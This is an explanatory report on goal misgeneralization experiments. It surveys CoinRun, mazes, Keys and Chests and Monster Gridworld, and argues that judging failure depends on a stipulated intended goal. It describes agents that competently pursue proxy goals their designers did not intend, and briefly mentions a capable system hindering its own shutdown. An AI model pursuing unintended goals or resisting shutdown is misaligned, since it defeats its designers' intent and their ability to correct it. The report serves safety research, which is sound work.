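# Goal misgeneralization experiments and their reliance on a stipulated intended goal

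## Background: rewards, learned policies and failure in new situations

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system, in a situation unlike those in its training, keeps the skills it learned but uses them towards a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mainly in small video games and mazes, often ones they built to produce the failure. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to pursue, including in situations that training never covered. According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the risk arises when some other goal calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal during training but not in new environments. This other goal is called a proxy goal, and pursuing it earns nearly the same reward as pursuing the intended goal in training, but not everywhere.

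### One small maze

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score instead of worked examples. One example is a maze from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). The maze is an eight-by-eight grid with walls and a goal object, such as a red cross, somewhere in it. The learner, called the agent, starts on one of the squares. At each step it receives a picture of the maze and moves up, down, left or right. If it moves into a wall, it stays where it is. An attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent reaches the goal object or after 200 steps.

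The arrangement of the maze at a given moment (the walls, the cross, the agent's own square) is the state, and the four moves are the actions. The policy is the rule the agent follows in choosing an action from what it observes. Here a neural network computes it, taking in the picture and giving out a probability for each move. The reward function is the formula that scores the agent's steps: +1 for the step that reaches the cross and −0.1 for every other step. Added up over an episode, the rewards make the return. An agent that arrives on its sixth move collects 5 × (−0.1) + 1 = 0.5. Thirty moves bring −1.9, and an agent that never arrives ends on −20. Many training methods also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return becomes

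G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 1 this is the plain sum.

Training runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to make moves that led to higher returns more probable. Brown and Young gave each training stage three million steps. Researchers often call the reward the agent's goal, and this shorthand does little harm during training. But the reward function shapes the weights only while training lasts. Afterwards, the network in this maze computes moves from pictures without using the reward. We therefore can't tell from the reward function whether the finished policy "goes for the cross". That depends on how the policy behaves, or on what happens inside it.

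### Generated levels and distribution shift

If the maze were the same in every episode, the agent could memorize one sequence of moves and never use the picture. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels in each of 16 video games (a level is one generated instance of a game or maze). In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. But when the researchers put the levels in random order, scores collapsed because the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

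The remedy is procedural generation, in which a program builds each level by randomly choosing its layout, the look of its objects and their positions within limits that the programmer sets. Agents still need to train on many levels. Cobbe and colleagues tried training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that agents needed as many as 10,000 before they did about as well on unseen levels as on familiar ones. An agent that passes such a test can reasonably be said to have learned a skill, such as getting past obstacles in an order it has never met before.

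Procedural generation varies only what its programmer lets it vary. In CoinRun, the first of the 16 games, the coin that earns the reward is always at the far right of the level. This is also true of unseen levels from the same generator, so testing an agent on them cannot show whether it depends on the coin's being there. To show that, a test has to change something that stayed fixed in training. A change between the situations an agent was trained on and those it then encounters is called a distribution shift, and moving the coin is one example. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) mentions a more practical case, a robot that learns in simulation and then encounters slightly different physics in the real world.

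### Why a network may rely on the wrong feature

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described a hypothetical experiment of this kind two years before anyone reported a real one. An agent learns to navigate mazes and receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so a reward function that gave 1 for reaching anything red would have produced the same rewards.

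| What the agent reaches | Reward for "reach a door" | Reward for "reach something red" | Present in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Blue door | 1 | 0 | No |
| Red object that is not a door | 0 | 1 | No |

If the designers had entered the second function by mistake, every number used in training would have been the same, and training would have produced the same network from the same random draws. The training record alone therefore cannot show whether the network is a door-seeker or a red-seeker.

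Image classifiers, which are not agents, can fail in the same way. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes switched places, because it had learned location. Shape would have fitted the training pictures just as well, and so would the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Similarly, a pneumonia detector did well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from elsewhere, because it had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan. The paper also describes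 laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish colours their eyes can barely register, but were in fact smelling the paint on the maze walls.

When several rules fit the training data, the one a network learns depends on chance and on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture and training method. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because its design makes it respond to a shape in much the same way wherever the shape appears.

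Training commonly favours features that are easier to compute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a case of this for a two-layer network. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so the network has to combine them to compute it. The third entry alone matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The network learns to use the third entry first, and the weight on it grows exponentially fast. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, there is little error left to correct, and the weights needed for the true rule stay small. If λ shrinks fast enough as the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the examples where the third entry matches the label and to zero on the others. This happens even with roughly the amount of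 data that would be enough to learn the true rule if the third entry carried no information. When λ stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the true rule, without forgetting the shortcut. The theorem covers classification in a toy network, so applying it to reinforcement learning requires assuming that similar dynamics hold there.

Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a compatible conclusion by treating learning as data compression. On their account, a network moves from a simple shortcut to a more complex feature only when the complex feature describes the data well enough to outweigh its added complexity. More data can cause this switch if the shortcut sometimes errs. In the red-door mazes "red" never errs, so more mazes of the same kind would not help.

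It is hard to predict which feature will be easiest for an agent to learn. Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape more than colour when faced with unfamiliar objects. An agent that Koch and colleagues trained to reach a yellow gem followed colour instead, choosing a yellow star over a red gem.

### Two ways to fail

An agent that scores badly after a distribution shift may have suffered a capability failure, meaning that it no longer acts competently towards any goal. In goal misgeneralization, the agent stays capable but acts as if pursuing an unintended goal. Koch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a policy that has learned to walk from one fixed square of a grid to another. If the goal moves, the policy may still walk competently to the square where the goal used to be, which is goal misgeneralization. If the start moves instead, a policy that had only memorized its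 route gets stuck, which is a capability failure.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) produced both failures in a single agent. The agent moved around a three-dimensional world full of obstacles and earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in that order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and was repeatedly penalised, even though it could observe its past reward. Its score was heavily negative, worse than the 0 or 1 that acting at random usually earns.

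Koch and colleagues argue more generally that incompetence causes accidents, whereas an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can steer into arbitrarily bad states and becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. This argument applies only where some outcomes are worse than doing nothing. In Brown and Young's maze, an agent that walks straight to the wrong object and stays there collects −20, the same as if it had been stuck against a wall. Accidents can also be serious. A self-driving car that fails to brake, Koch and colleagues' own example of incompetence, may kill someone. The argument is therefore about how bad outcomes can get as systems become more capable, not about which failure does more damage in a given case.

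Brown and Young found that agents often keep consistent preferences after a shift, rather than simply becoming confused. They placed each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 pairings. For each agent, they fitted a single score to each object, similar to a chess player's rating, and tested the scores on pairings they had held back. In about 90% of cases, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although nothing in training had rewarded this consistency. Preferences from a first stage of training also tended to survive a second stage with a different goal object. Brown and Young consider this a concern because developers also train frontier AI systems in several stages, some of them meant to shape the system's values.

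### How the idea got its name

Informal discussion of the problem goes back at least to 2016. Hubinger and colleagues introduced terms for it in 2019, starting from the difference between what a system is optimized for and what it optimizes. A bottle cap is optimized for keeping water in, but it doesn't optimize anything itself. Training could, however, produce a neural network that searches among possible plans for those that score well on an objective stored inside it. They called such a network a mesa-optimizer. They compared this to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction, though humans sometimes decide not to have children. They distinguished the stored objective from the behavioural objective, which is the reward function that the agent's actions appear to optimize, and noted that a system's capabilities might generalize to a new situation while its objective does not.

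Mikulik (2019) generalized that remark in *2-D Robustness*, a short note from the same collaboration. Engineers usually treat robustness as one quantity, how well a system keeps working in new conditions. Mikulik proposed two, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the training objective, and concluded that we might prefer some systems to lose their capabilities entirely rather than competently pursue the wrong goal. A capable enough system might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik acknowledged that neither quantity had an obvious measure.

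In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Hubinger then named the two axes "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". He defined both through the behavioural objective, so neither required a search process inside the network. Koch and colleagues used the term "objective robustness" for their 2021 experiments, which were the first explicit demonstrations of its failure. In one experiment, an agent trained on CoinRun ran past a relocated coin to the end of the level. Shah and colleagues preferred the term "goal misgeneralization". Koch and colleagues adopted it in the later version of their paper, partly because "objective robustness failure" could be confused with badly chosen rewards. Other researchers usually cite that version under Langosco's name.

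The concept had changed along with the label. In 2019 the central worry was an objective represented inside the network. Experimenters in 2021 and 2022 did not assume such a representation and attributed a goal to an agent wherever doing so helped describe or predict its behavior. This made it possible to demonstrate the phenomenon in a video game, and it made the word "goal" depend on an observer's description.

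Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralization as a problem of underspecified feedback, where every reward is correct but more than one goal fits the rewards. It can be confused with the problem of misspecified feedback, where the reward function rewards something the designers do not want, so an agent can score highly by doing it.

The red-door mazes are underspecified in this way. Their rewards were correct on every level, but they fitted "reach a door" and "reach something red" equally well, so they don't determine which goal is the right one. An agent that later runs to a red box has made a mistake only because the designers intended it to reach a door. Geirhos and colleagues say of their stars and moons that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

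## Building an experiment that separates a goal from its proxy

In the red-door mazes, only a level where door-seeking and red-seeking call for different moves could show which of the two an agent had learned. The founding experiments on goal misgeneralization, from 2021 and 2022, create such levels on purpose. Their designers work through five steps:

1. Choose an intended goal and write a reward function that pays for reaching it.
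2. Find a feature that accompanies the goal throughout training, such as a fixed place where the goal object stands. Pursuing that feature is the proxy goal.
3. Train the agent on many levels in which the goal and the feature coincide.
4. Build test levels in which they come apart, and change as little else as possible.
5. Run the trained agent on the test levels, without having shown it any of them and without training it further.

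Researchers call the last rule a zero-shot protocol. If the agent could train on the test levels, the rewards there would correct its behaviour, and the experiment would measure how quickly it relearns.

### What has to be in place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the later version of the 2021 paper on objective robustness, names two preconditions for the failure. First, the training levels must be diverse enough for the agent to learn skills that still work after the shift, instead of memorizing sequences of moves. Second, some proxy goal must correlate with the reward in training but not in the test. An agent that scored well in training was pursuing something that correlated with the reward there, so without a proxy it would have had no wrong goal to learn.

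Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet. Almost every real task needs varied training, and complex environments are full of proxies. Even when both conditions hold, the agent may still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends mostly on the inductive biases of the network and the training method. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour proxies that rely on simpler features, or that are "denser" than the intended goal, meaning that the agent makes progress on them more often. They cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience often earned more of the true reward when their designers trained them on a proxy for it.

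*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* later gave step 4 an exact meaning. Take one level, and let V(π) be the return that a policy π can expect there under the intended goal. Let V* be the highest return that any policy can expect. The level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. It is a distinguishing level, by a margin C, if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has

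V(π) < V* − C.

Training in a non-distinguishing level cannot discourage an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly, because that agent already earns all the available reward. Moving the goal object does not always produce a distinguishing level. If a mouse has learned to go to one corner of a maze and the cheese lies on the only route there, the mouse collects the cheese on its way. In the experiments of Langosco and colleagues, none of the training levels were distinguishing.

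### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unseen levels, not to study goals. The agent controls a character that starts at the far left of the level and must get past fixed and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and only the coin brings a reward. A level ends when the character takes the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. A harder variant in the same paper scatters several coins over the platforms, so the designers could technically have placed the single coin elsewhere.

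Langosco and colleagues kept this arrangement for training. Because the standard benchmark already contained the proxy, they had to build only the test. Their reward function gave 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else.

In this family of games, the agent receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image and chooses among 15 actions, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). Langosco and colleagues used a network that had no memory and received one image at a time. The input did not label the coin, the end wall or the enemies, so the network had to learn from the pixels which parts of the image mattered.

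They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method. The network processes the picture in shared layers that feed two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, and the critic estimates the return still to come. After the agent plays for a while, PPO compares the results of each action with the critic's estimate. It then makes the action more probable if the results were better than estimated, and less probable if they were worse. PPO also limits how much one update can change these probabilities, which keeps training stable.

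Training ran for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In the 2018 study, Cobbe and colleagues found substantial overfitting below 4,000 levels and some even at 16,000, so the training set probably more than met the diversity precondition. The trained agent reached the end of the training levels competently.

For the test, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random spot the character could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. Agents trained from different random starting points did the same. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned proxy as "move right". Other descriptions also fit these runs, such as "go to the tall wall at the end", but a further test with a wall the character could pass through favoured "move right".

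This proxy may be easier to learn than "get the coin" because it is simple in terms of actions, as Koch and colleagues suggested in 2021. The agent only has to keep moving right. The timing of the reward may help too. A good player of the original game needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in training, a coin 50 steps away is worth about 9.5 and one 500 steps away about 6.1. Moving right therefore raises the expected return in every level, whether or not the agent can recognize a coin. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment shows only which way the agent went and does not test why training led there.

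The experimenters' choices of what to change and what to keep at test time are equally important. In conference slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues show a CoinRun agent whose picture they corrupted by altering the contrast, as an example of capability failure. Moving the coin leaves the obstacles looking and behaving as they did in training, so the agent's learned skills still apply.

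### Counting the coins an agent hits by accident

An agent that runs to the end of every level will still collect the coins in its path, so a count of collected coins needs a baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a runner that cannot see the coin would touch it in 30 of 100 test levels. Collecting 30 coins would then be no evidence that an agent seeks them, but collecting 90 would be clear evidence.

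Langosco and colleagues computed this base rate by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. They counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and reached the end of the level. Their agent did this less often than it would have with an invisible coin, even though the coin had never moved in training. So the visible coin seems to have influenced the agent somewhat, without being what it mainly pursued.

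When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that the coin had less influence. Over 1,000 episodes, their agent earned nearly the same average reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it collected coins only by running into them. They used a different training algorithm, a network with memory and about 100 million training levels, and any of these changes could explain the difference in results. In both experiments, the end of the level influenced the agent far more than the coin did.

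The baseline also helps avoid overstating the result. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes the CoinRun agents as ones that "avoid the coin". An agent that avoided coins would collect fewer of them than a runner that ignored them, but neither experiment found this.

### Cheese in the corner

"Move right" is a crude rule that happens to work in a game where every level runs from left to right. The corner maze requires more of the agent, a mouse whose reward is a piece of cheese. Kruskal's algorithm generates each maze by removing walls in random order, but only those between squares that are not yet connected, so there is exactly one route between any two squares. The mouse therefore has to find the route afresh in each new maze, even to reach a fixed place.

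In the original game, the cheese lies at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues put it in the upper right corner of every training maze, then tested the agent in the original game. In the CoinRun experiment, by contrast, the agent trained on standard levels and was tested on modified ones.

The trained mouse ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. It found its way there through mazes it had never seen, so its route-finding still worked after the shift.

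The proxy was a location, the corner, and it was easier because the network did not have to search for it in each picture. The corner is always in the same part of the picture. Simpler movements cannot explain the difference, since getting to the corner takes as much route-finding as getting to the cheese. A purely convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, for the reason Geirhos and colleagues give in the case of the stars and moons. But the network Langosco and colleagues used has fully connected layers above the convolutional ones, and these can treat each part of the picture differently.

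In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. Here it is less obvious which choice should count as the error.

### Keys and Chests

Unlike CoinRun and the corner maze, Keys and Chests, which Langosco and colleagues built from an earlier proposal, uses a proxy that does not fit the training levels perfectly. The agent moves through a maze with keys and chests and picks up any key it touches. Touching a chest while carrying a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and none for picking up keys.

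The number of chests that an agent can open is at most

min(number of keys, number of chests).

In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so each additional key let the agent open one more chest. The test reversed the ratio, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests closed. Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

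Their explanation for the proxy is density. An agent needs a separate key for each chest, so key collection starts earlier than chest opening and happens at least as often. Collecting a key was also nearly always the right next step in the training levels.

An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest loses only time. At a discount factor of 0.999, opening a chest 100 steps late reduces its value by about 10%. An agent that keeps trying to collect the keys already in its inventory misses the chests altogether. Langosco and colleagues report that the average return was much lower in the test than in training, but this comparison is only informative if the limit on opened chests is similar in both. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a later version of the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in training levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in test levels, so the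 limit is three chests in both.

### Monster Gridworld

Shah and colleagues built a case in which only the length of the episode changes, while the rules and the starting number of each kind of object stay the same. The agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that begins with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earns the agent 1 point. The monsters chase the agent, and it loses 1 point if one catches it without a shield. If the agent is carrying a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. Each turn, a monster has a 20% chance of moving twice, so the agent cannot simply outrun it. The agent can carry up to ten shields but earns nothing for picking them up.

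The best policy is to focus on shields while monsters remain and on apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step episodes. For comparison, they also trained agents on episodes of 100 and 200 steps. For each training length, they trained with ten random seeds, set aside the best and the worst, and tested the other eight on 100 episodes each.

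Monsters are almost always present in the first 25 steps, but later, trained agents have often destroyed all of them. This success causes the distribution shift, so the experimenter doesn't have to rearrange the environment. After that point, agents trained on short episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 200-step episodes collected shields only about as often as an agent moving at random, and agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to the 200-step agents.

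The proxy was to prefer shields to apples at all times. The intended goal adds the condition "only while there are monsters", which rarely made a difference within 25 steps. This fits the compression account of Kasetty and colleagues, since the condition would have made the rule more complex for little gain. The agents did not lack information, since they could see the whole grid, including when it had no monsters. In training they were also rewarded for the apples they ate and never for collecting shields.

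Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals between the intended goal and the proxy, all of which do well in short episodes. The agents trained on 25-step episodes fell in the middle. They collected more shields and fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes, but they did not ignore apples. Whether such an agent learned the intended goal or the proxy is therefore a matter of degree. The experimenters could still measure how far its behaviour was from the intended behaviour by comparing it with agents trained on full-length episodes. CoinRun's randomly placed coins and invisible-coin baseline provide the opposite reference, showing how an agent completely indifferent to the goal would behave.

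### What a hand-built case can show

These experiments show that goal misgeneralization can happen even with a correct reward function and a very large number of varied levels. One could object that the result was bound to occur in CoinRun and the corner maze, since an agent can easily learn the unintended goal when both goals earn identical rewards throughout training. The objection is fair for those two games, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the failure is unavoidable there if the inductive biases don't match the intended goal.

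The results are still informative for two reasons. First, it was not clear beforehand that networks of this kind would keep their skills after the shift, and if they had lost them, there would have been no goal to attribute to them. Second, the proxy in Monster Gridworld and Keys and Chests was imperfect, so the training rewards contained some evidence against it, but the agents learned it anyway, at least in part.

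Hand-built cases can't show how often goal misgeneralization occurs when nobody sets out to produce it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that many of their examples were designed to display the failure and so provide little information about how likely it is. To estimate that likelihood, they propose taking the features that stay fixed in a training environment, varying each one separately at test time, and counting what fraction lead to goal misgeneralization. CoinRun provides only one feature for such a count, the coin's position, which did lead to the failure. The experiment doesn't cover other fixed features that might have been varied without harm.

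Cases that nobody designed are some help. One is the agent that followed its partner between coloured spheres, which Shah and colleagues describe as found "in the wild" because other researchers had trained it for a different purpose. However, the misleading partner in the test was still a deliberate choice.

Another example comes from Pong, the Atari game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports on an agent that easily beat the computer-controlled opponent in the ordinary game but could not return the ball when the researchers hid the opponent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) explains that the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so the agent had learned to estimate the ball's height from that paddle. The same paper alters other Atari games,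 mostly by simplifying them, and concludes that agents consistently rely on shortcuts.

The 2024 paper compares the Pong case with CoinRun, but the CoinRun agent can still navigate the level after the shift, while the Pong agent can no longer return the ball. By the definitions used here, the Pong case is a capability failure. The Atari results are good evidence that ordinary training produces shortcuts even when no experimenter designs it to, but much weaker evidence about how often it produces a wrong goal that the agent pursues competently.

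### What later work changed

CoinRun quickly became a standard test for goal misgeneralization and remains the usual illustration of it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, call the test one of the key standard challenges in the field and present an agent that solves it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) covers far more capable systems but still explains goal misgeneralization with the agent that ignored the relocated coin.

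*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* rebuilds the earlier corner maze and Keys and Chests experiments as simpler grid games, with the corner now at the top left. The simpler games let researchers generate and classify levels themselves, so they can set the share of training levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy anywhere from zero to all of them. The original experiments can then be treated as one end of that range. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training which is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that misgeneralizes. Like the experiments, the proof shows that misgeneralization can happen but not how often it does.

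Brown and Young took on the question of prediction, which the 2022 papers had left to future work. Langosco and colleagues had asked which proxies agents are most likely to learn, and Shah and colleagues had noted that their framework does not say in advance whether training will yield the intended goal or another one. Brown and Young's method tries to work out an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It gives each feature of an object, such as "red" or "cross", a learned value. The values of an object's features add up to a total v, and the predicted probability that the agent reaches the object, when the alternative is reaching nothing, is

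e^v / (1 + e^v).

The method then simulates training. Each stage raises the value of the features that the goal object has. Some features gain value faster than others, and some of the gain spills over to other features. The whole model has 57 adjustable numbers, which it shares across 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, so earlier goals still affect preferences. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model.

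The predictions were made in a narrow setting. All the agents shared one network design and training algorithm, and each was trained from a single random seed. The features that mattered most, such as shape, partly reflect the biases of convolutional networks.

The design also departs from the five steps above because Brown and Young do not choose one proxy in advance and build a test around it. Instead, they test the agent on pairs drawn from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes it never saw in training. For most pairs, nobody had decided which object the agent should choose, so the results describe its preferences without classifying any of them as mistakes.

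## Where the intended goal comes from

An agent's choice between two objects is a mistake only if someone has decided which one it should choose. The founding experiments express this decision through the reward on the test levels. A simplified version of CoinRun shows how much depends on that decision.

Suppose the coin touches the end wall in every training level, so reaching one means reaching the other. In the test level, the coin sits on a platform halfway along. One agent, the runner, always goes to the wall, and another, the collector, always goes to the coin and stays there. The last two columns of the table give their rewards under two possible reward functions.

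| Agent and level | What it reaches | 10 for reaching the coin | 10 for reaching the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, training | Coin and wall | 10 | 10 |
| Collector, training | Coin and wall | 10 | 10 |
| Runner, test | Wall | 0 | 10 |
| Collector, test | Coin | 10 | 0 |

A reward function for reaching the coin and one for reaching the wall agree on everything that happens in training. If the designers intended the agent to reach the coin, an agent that runs to the wall instead has misgeneralized, and one that goes to the coin has succeeded. These judgments reverse if the designers intended the agent to reach the wall, even though both agents' networks and moves are the same.

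Langosco and colleagues write the reward as a function R that assigns a number to each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. R covers all valid states, so it has values for levels with a relocated coin as well. Training uses only some of its values. Let D be the set of all steps the agent could take in the training levels. As in the red-door mazes, any other function R₂ with

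R₂(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) for every step (s, a, s′) in D

would have produced the same network. The values outside D had no effect on the agent. They come from the designers alone.

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of a reward function R. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test levels but still acts in a goal-directed way there. Relabelling the intended goal affects only whether the reward is low, since the runner heads for the wall just as steadily whichever goal was intended. Once R is defined everywhere, applying the definition is a formal matter, but the definition doesn't determine how to extend R from the training levels to the test levels.

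Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without a reward function over states, so that the definition applies to any learning system. They count a goal as consistent with a model's behaviour in a given setting if that behaviour can be seen as performing the task well. In each of their examples, both the intended goal and the misgeneralized goal fit the behaviour in training, but only the misgeneralized goal fits it in the test. During training, the two goals therefore differ only in that the experimenters wanted one of them. Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting, so changing which goal is labelled as intended also changes which capability an experimenter has to check.

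### How far relabelling can go

In CoinRun, the intended goal and the proxy are easy to swap because the proxy fits the training levels perfectly. Keys and Chests can't be relabelled with "collect keys" as the intended goal, because the agent was rewarded only for opening chests. A designer who wanted the agent to collect keys would have written a different reward function, with visibly different results in training.

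A more contrived function could reward chests in levels where they outnumber keys, as they did throughout training, and reward keys in all other levels. This function matches every reward the agent received, and it makes the agent's key collecting in the test levels a success. In principle, such a function always exists if a formula can distinguish the test levels from the training levels. But nobody would want an agent to pursue this goal. Relabelling is a serious challenge only when a designer might plausibly have had the rival goal. In CoinRun, for example, the rival goal is to reach the end of the level, which is the usual aim in games of this type.

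In Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld, the experimenter chooses even less. The agent is rewarded for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more are standing. It learns continuously, with no separate test phase and no resets. At first it was so clumsy that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then got almost no reward for a long time, before it learned to spare trees when few were left. When Shah and colleagues set the regrowth rate of an empty forest to zero, the agent still cut down every tree and could never recover.

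"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" describes the intended goal in its tree-chopping example as chopping sustainably and the misgeneralized goal as chopping as fast as possible. The low reward in this example is reward the agent itself continues to receive, so no one has to extend a reward function to new levels to calculate it. The designers do choose the time horizon, though. If only the next few steps mattered, clearing the forest could be the right policy.

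### A yellow gem or a red line

At the other extreme, Langosco and colleagues leave the intended goal open in one maze experiment. In CoinRun and the corner maze, the two possible goals were an object and a position. For this experiment, the researchers wanted no positional cue, so that the agent would have to choose between two visual features.

In one experiment, an agent trained in mazes where the reward was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. It had to find the line by sight, and could do so by colour, shape or both. The test mazes instead contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but otherwise it went for the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem.

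That exclusion makes sense because these mazes have only one route between any two squares, so an agent heading for the gem would sometimes touch the line on its way. In other mazes, the gem lies on the route to the line, so even an agent heading for the line reaches the gem first. Langosco and colleagues mention no exclusion for such mazes, so the 89% may somewhat overstate the preference for yellow. The preference is still clear, since an agent indifferent between the two objects would reach each about half the time.

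Whether the agent made a mistake depends on what its designer intended. In the experiment's caption, Langosco and colleagues call the agent's behavior goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Elsewhere in the paper, they drop the condition and list "navigating to the yellow object" among the learned goals that are not robust proxies for the intended one. But the training rewards fit the goal of reaching yellow objects exactly as well as the goal of reaching lines, so a designer who wanted yellow objects would consider the same 89% a good result.

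The training goal can also be read literally, as reaching a yellow line. Neither test object is a yellow line, so no policy could earn the reward and the agent lost nothing by choosing the gem. In the terms of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, such a maze does not distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, because the gem-seeker gets the best return achievable under the intended goal. Choosing the gem is therefore a failure if the intended goal is to reach lines, a success if it is to reach yellow things, and neither if it is to reach yellow lines.

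The experiment measured this network's preference for colour over shape after this training, and that finding is the same under all three readings. The training setup had not specified the intended behaviour outside the training conditions, or "out of distribution" (OOD). Langosco and colleagues conclude that a correct reward function does not guarantee the right generalization here, and that it may take more varied training levels or a different inductive bias to "specify the intended OOD behavior".

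### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

So far, this report has used "goal" for both what the designers want and what their reward function rewards. Shah and colleagues separate the two, using a scheme from Pedro Ortega and colleagues. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the hypothetical objective that describes the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is the one they use to build the system, such as a reward function. The revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what the system does. Because Shah and colleagues treat goals as specific to a setting, a system can have one revealed objective in training and another in the test, and several may fit its behaviour even within one setting.

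A gap between wishes and blueprint is called specification gaming, or outer misalignment. A gap between blueprint and behaviour is called goal misgeneralization, or inner misalignment. This distinction works well when the blueprint clearly covers the situation in question, but in the simplified CoinRun, the blueprint covers the situation only through values that training never used. The table classifies the runner, the agent that goes to the wall, by these two gaps.

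| Designers want | Reward function pays for | Classification of the runner |
|---|---|---|
| Coin | Coin | Goal misgeneralization |
| Coin | Wall, by mistake | Specification gaming |
| Wall | Wall | Success |
| Wall | Coin, by mistake | Low test reward, but satisfied designers |

All four rows describe the same network after the same training, and in the first two the designers also want the same thing. The failure falls into a different category in each of those two rows because of a line of code that never affected a reward in training.

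Shah and colleagues' distinction between misspecified and underspecified feedback gives a different test, under which the second row is also goal misgeneralization, because every reward in training was for an episode in which the agent reached the coin. This test seems better, since only the rewards given in training could have shaped the agent. But if the unused part of the reward function doesn't matter, the runner's error must be a departure from the wishes, which no one wrote down in the code, rather than from the blueprint.

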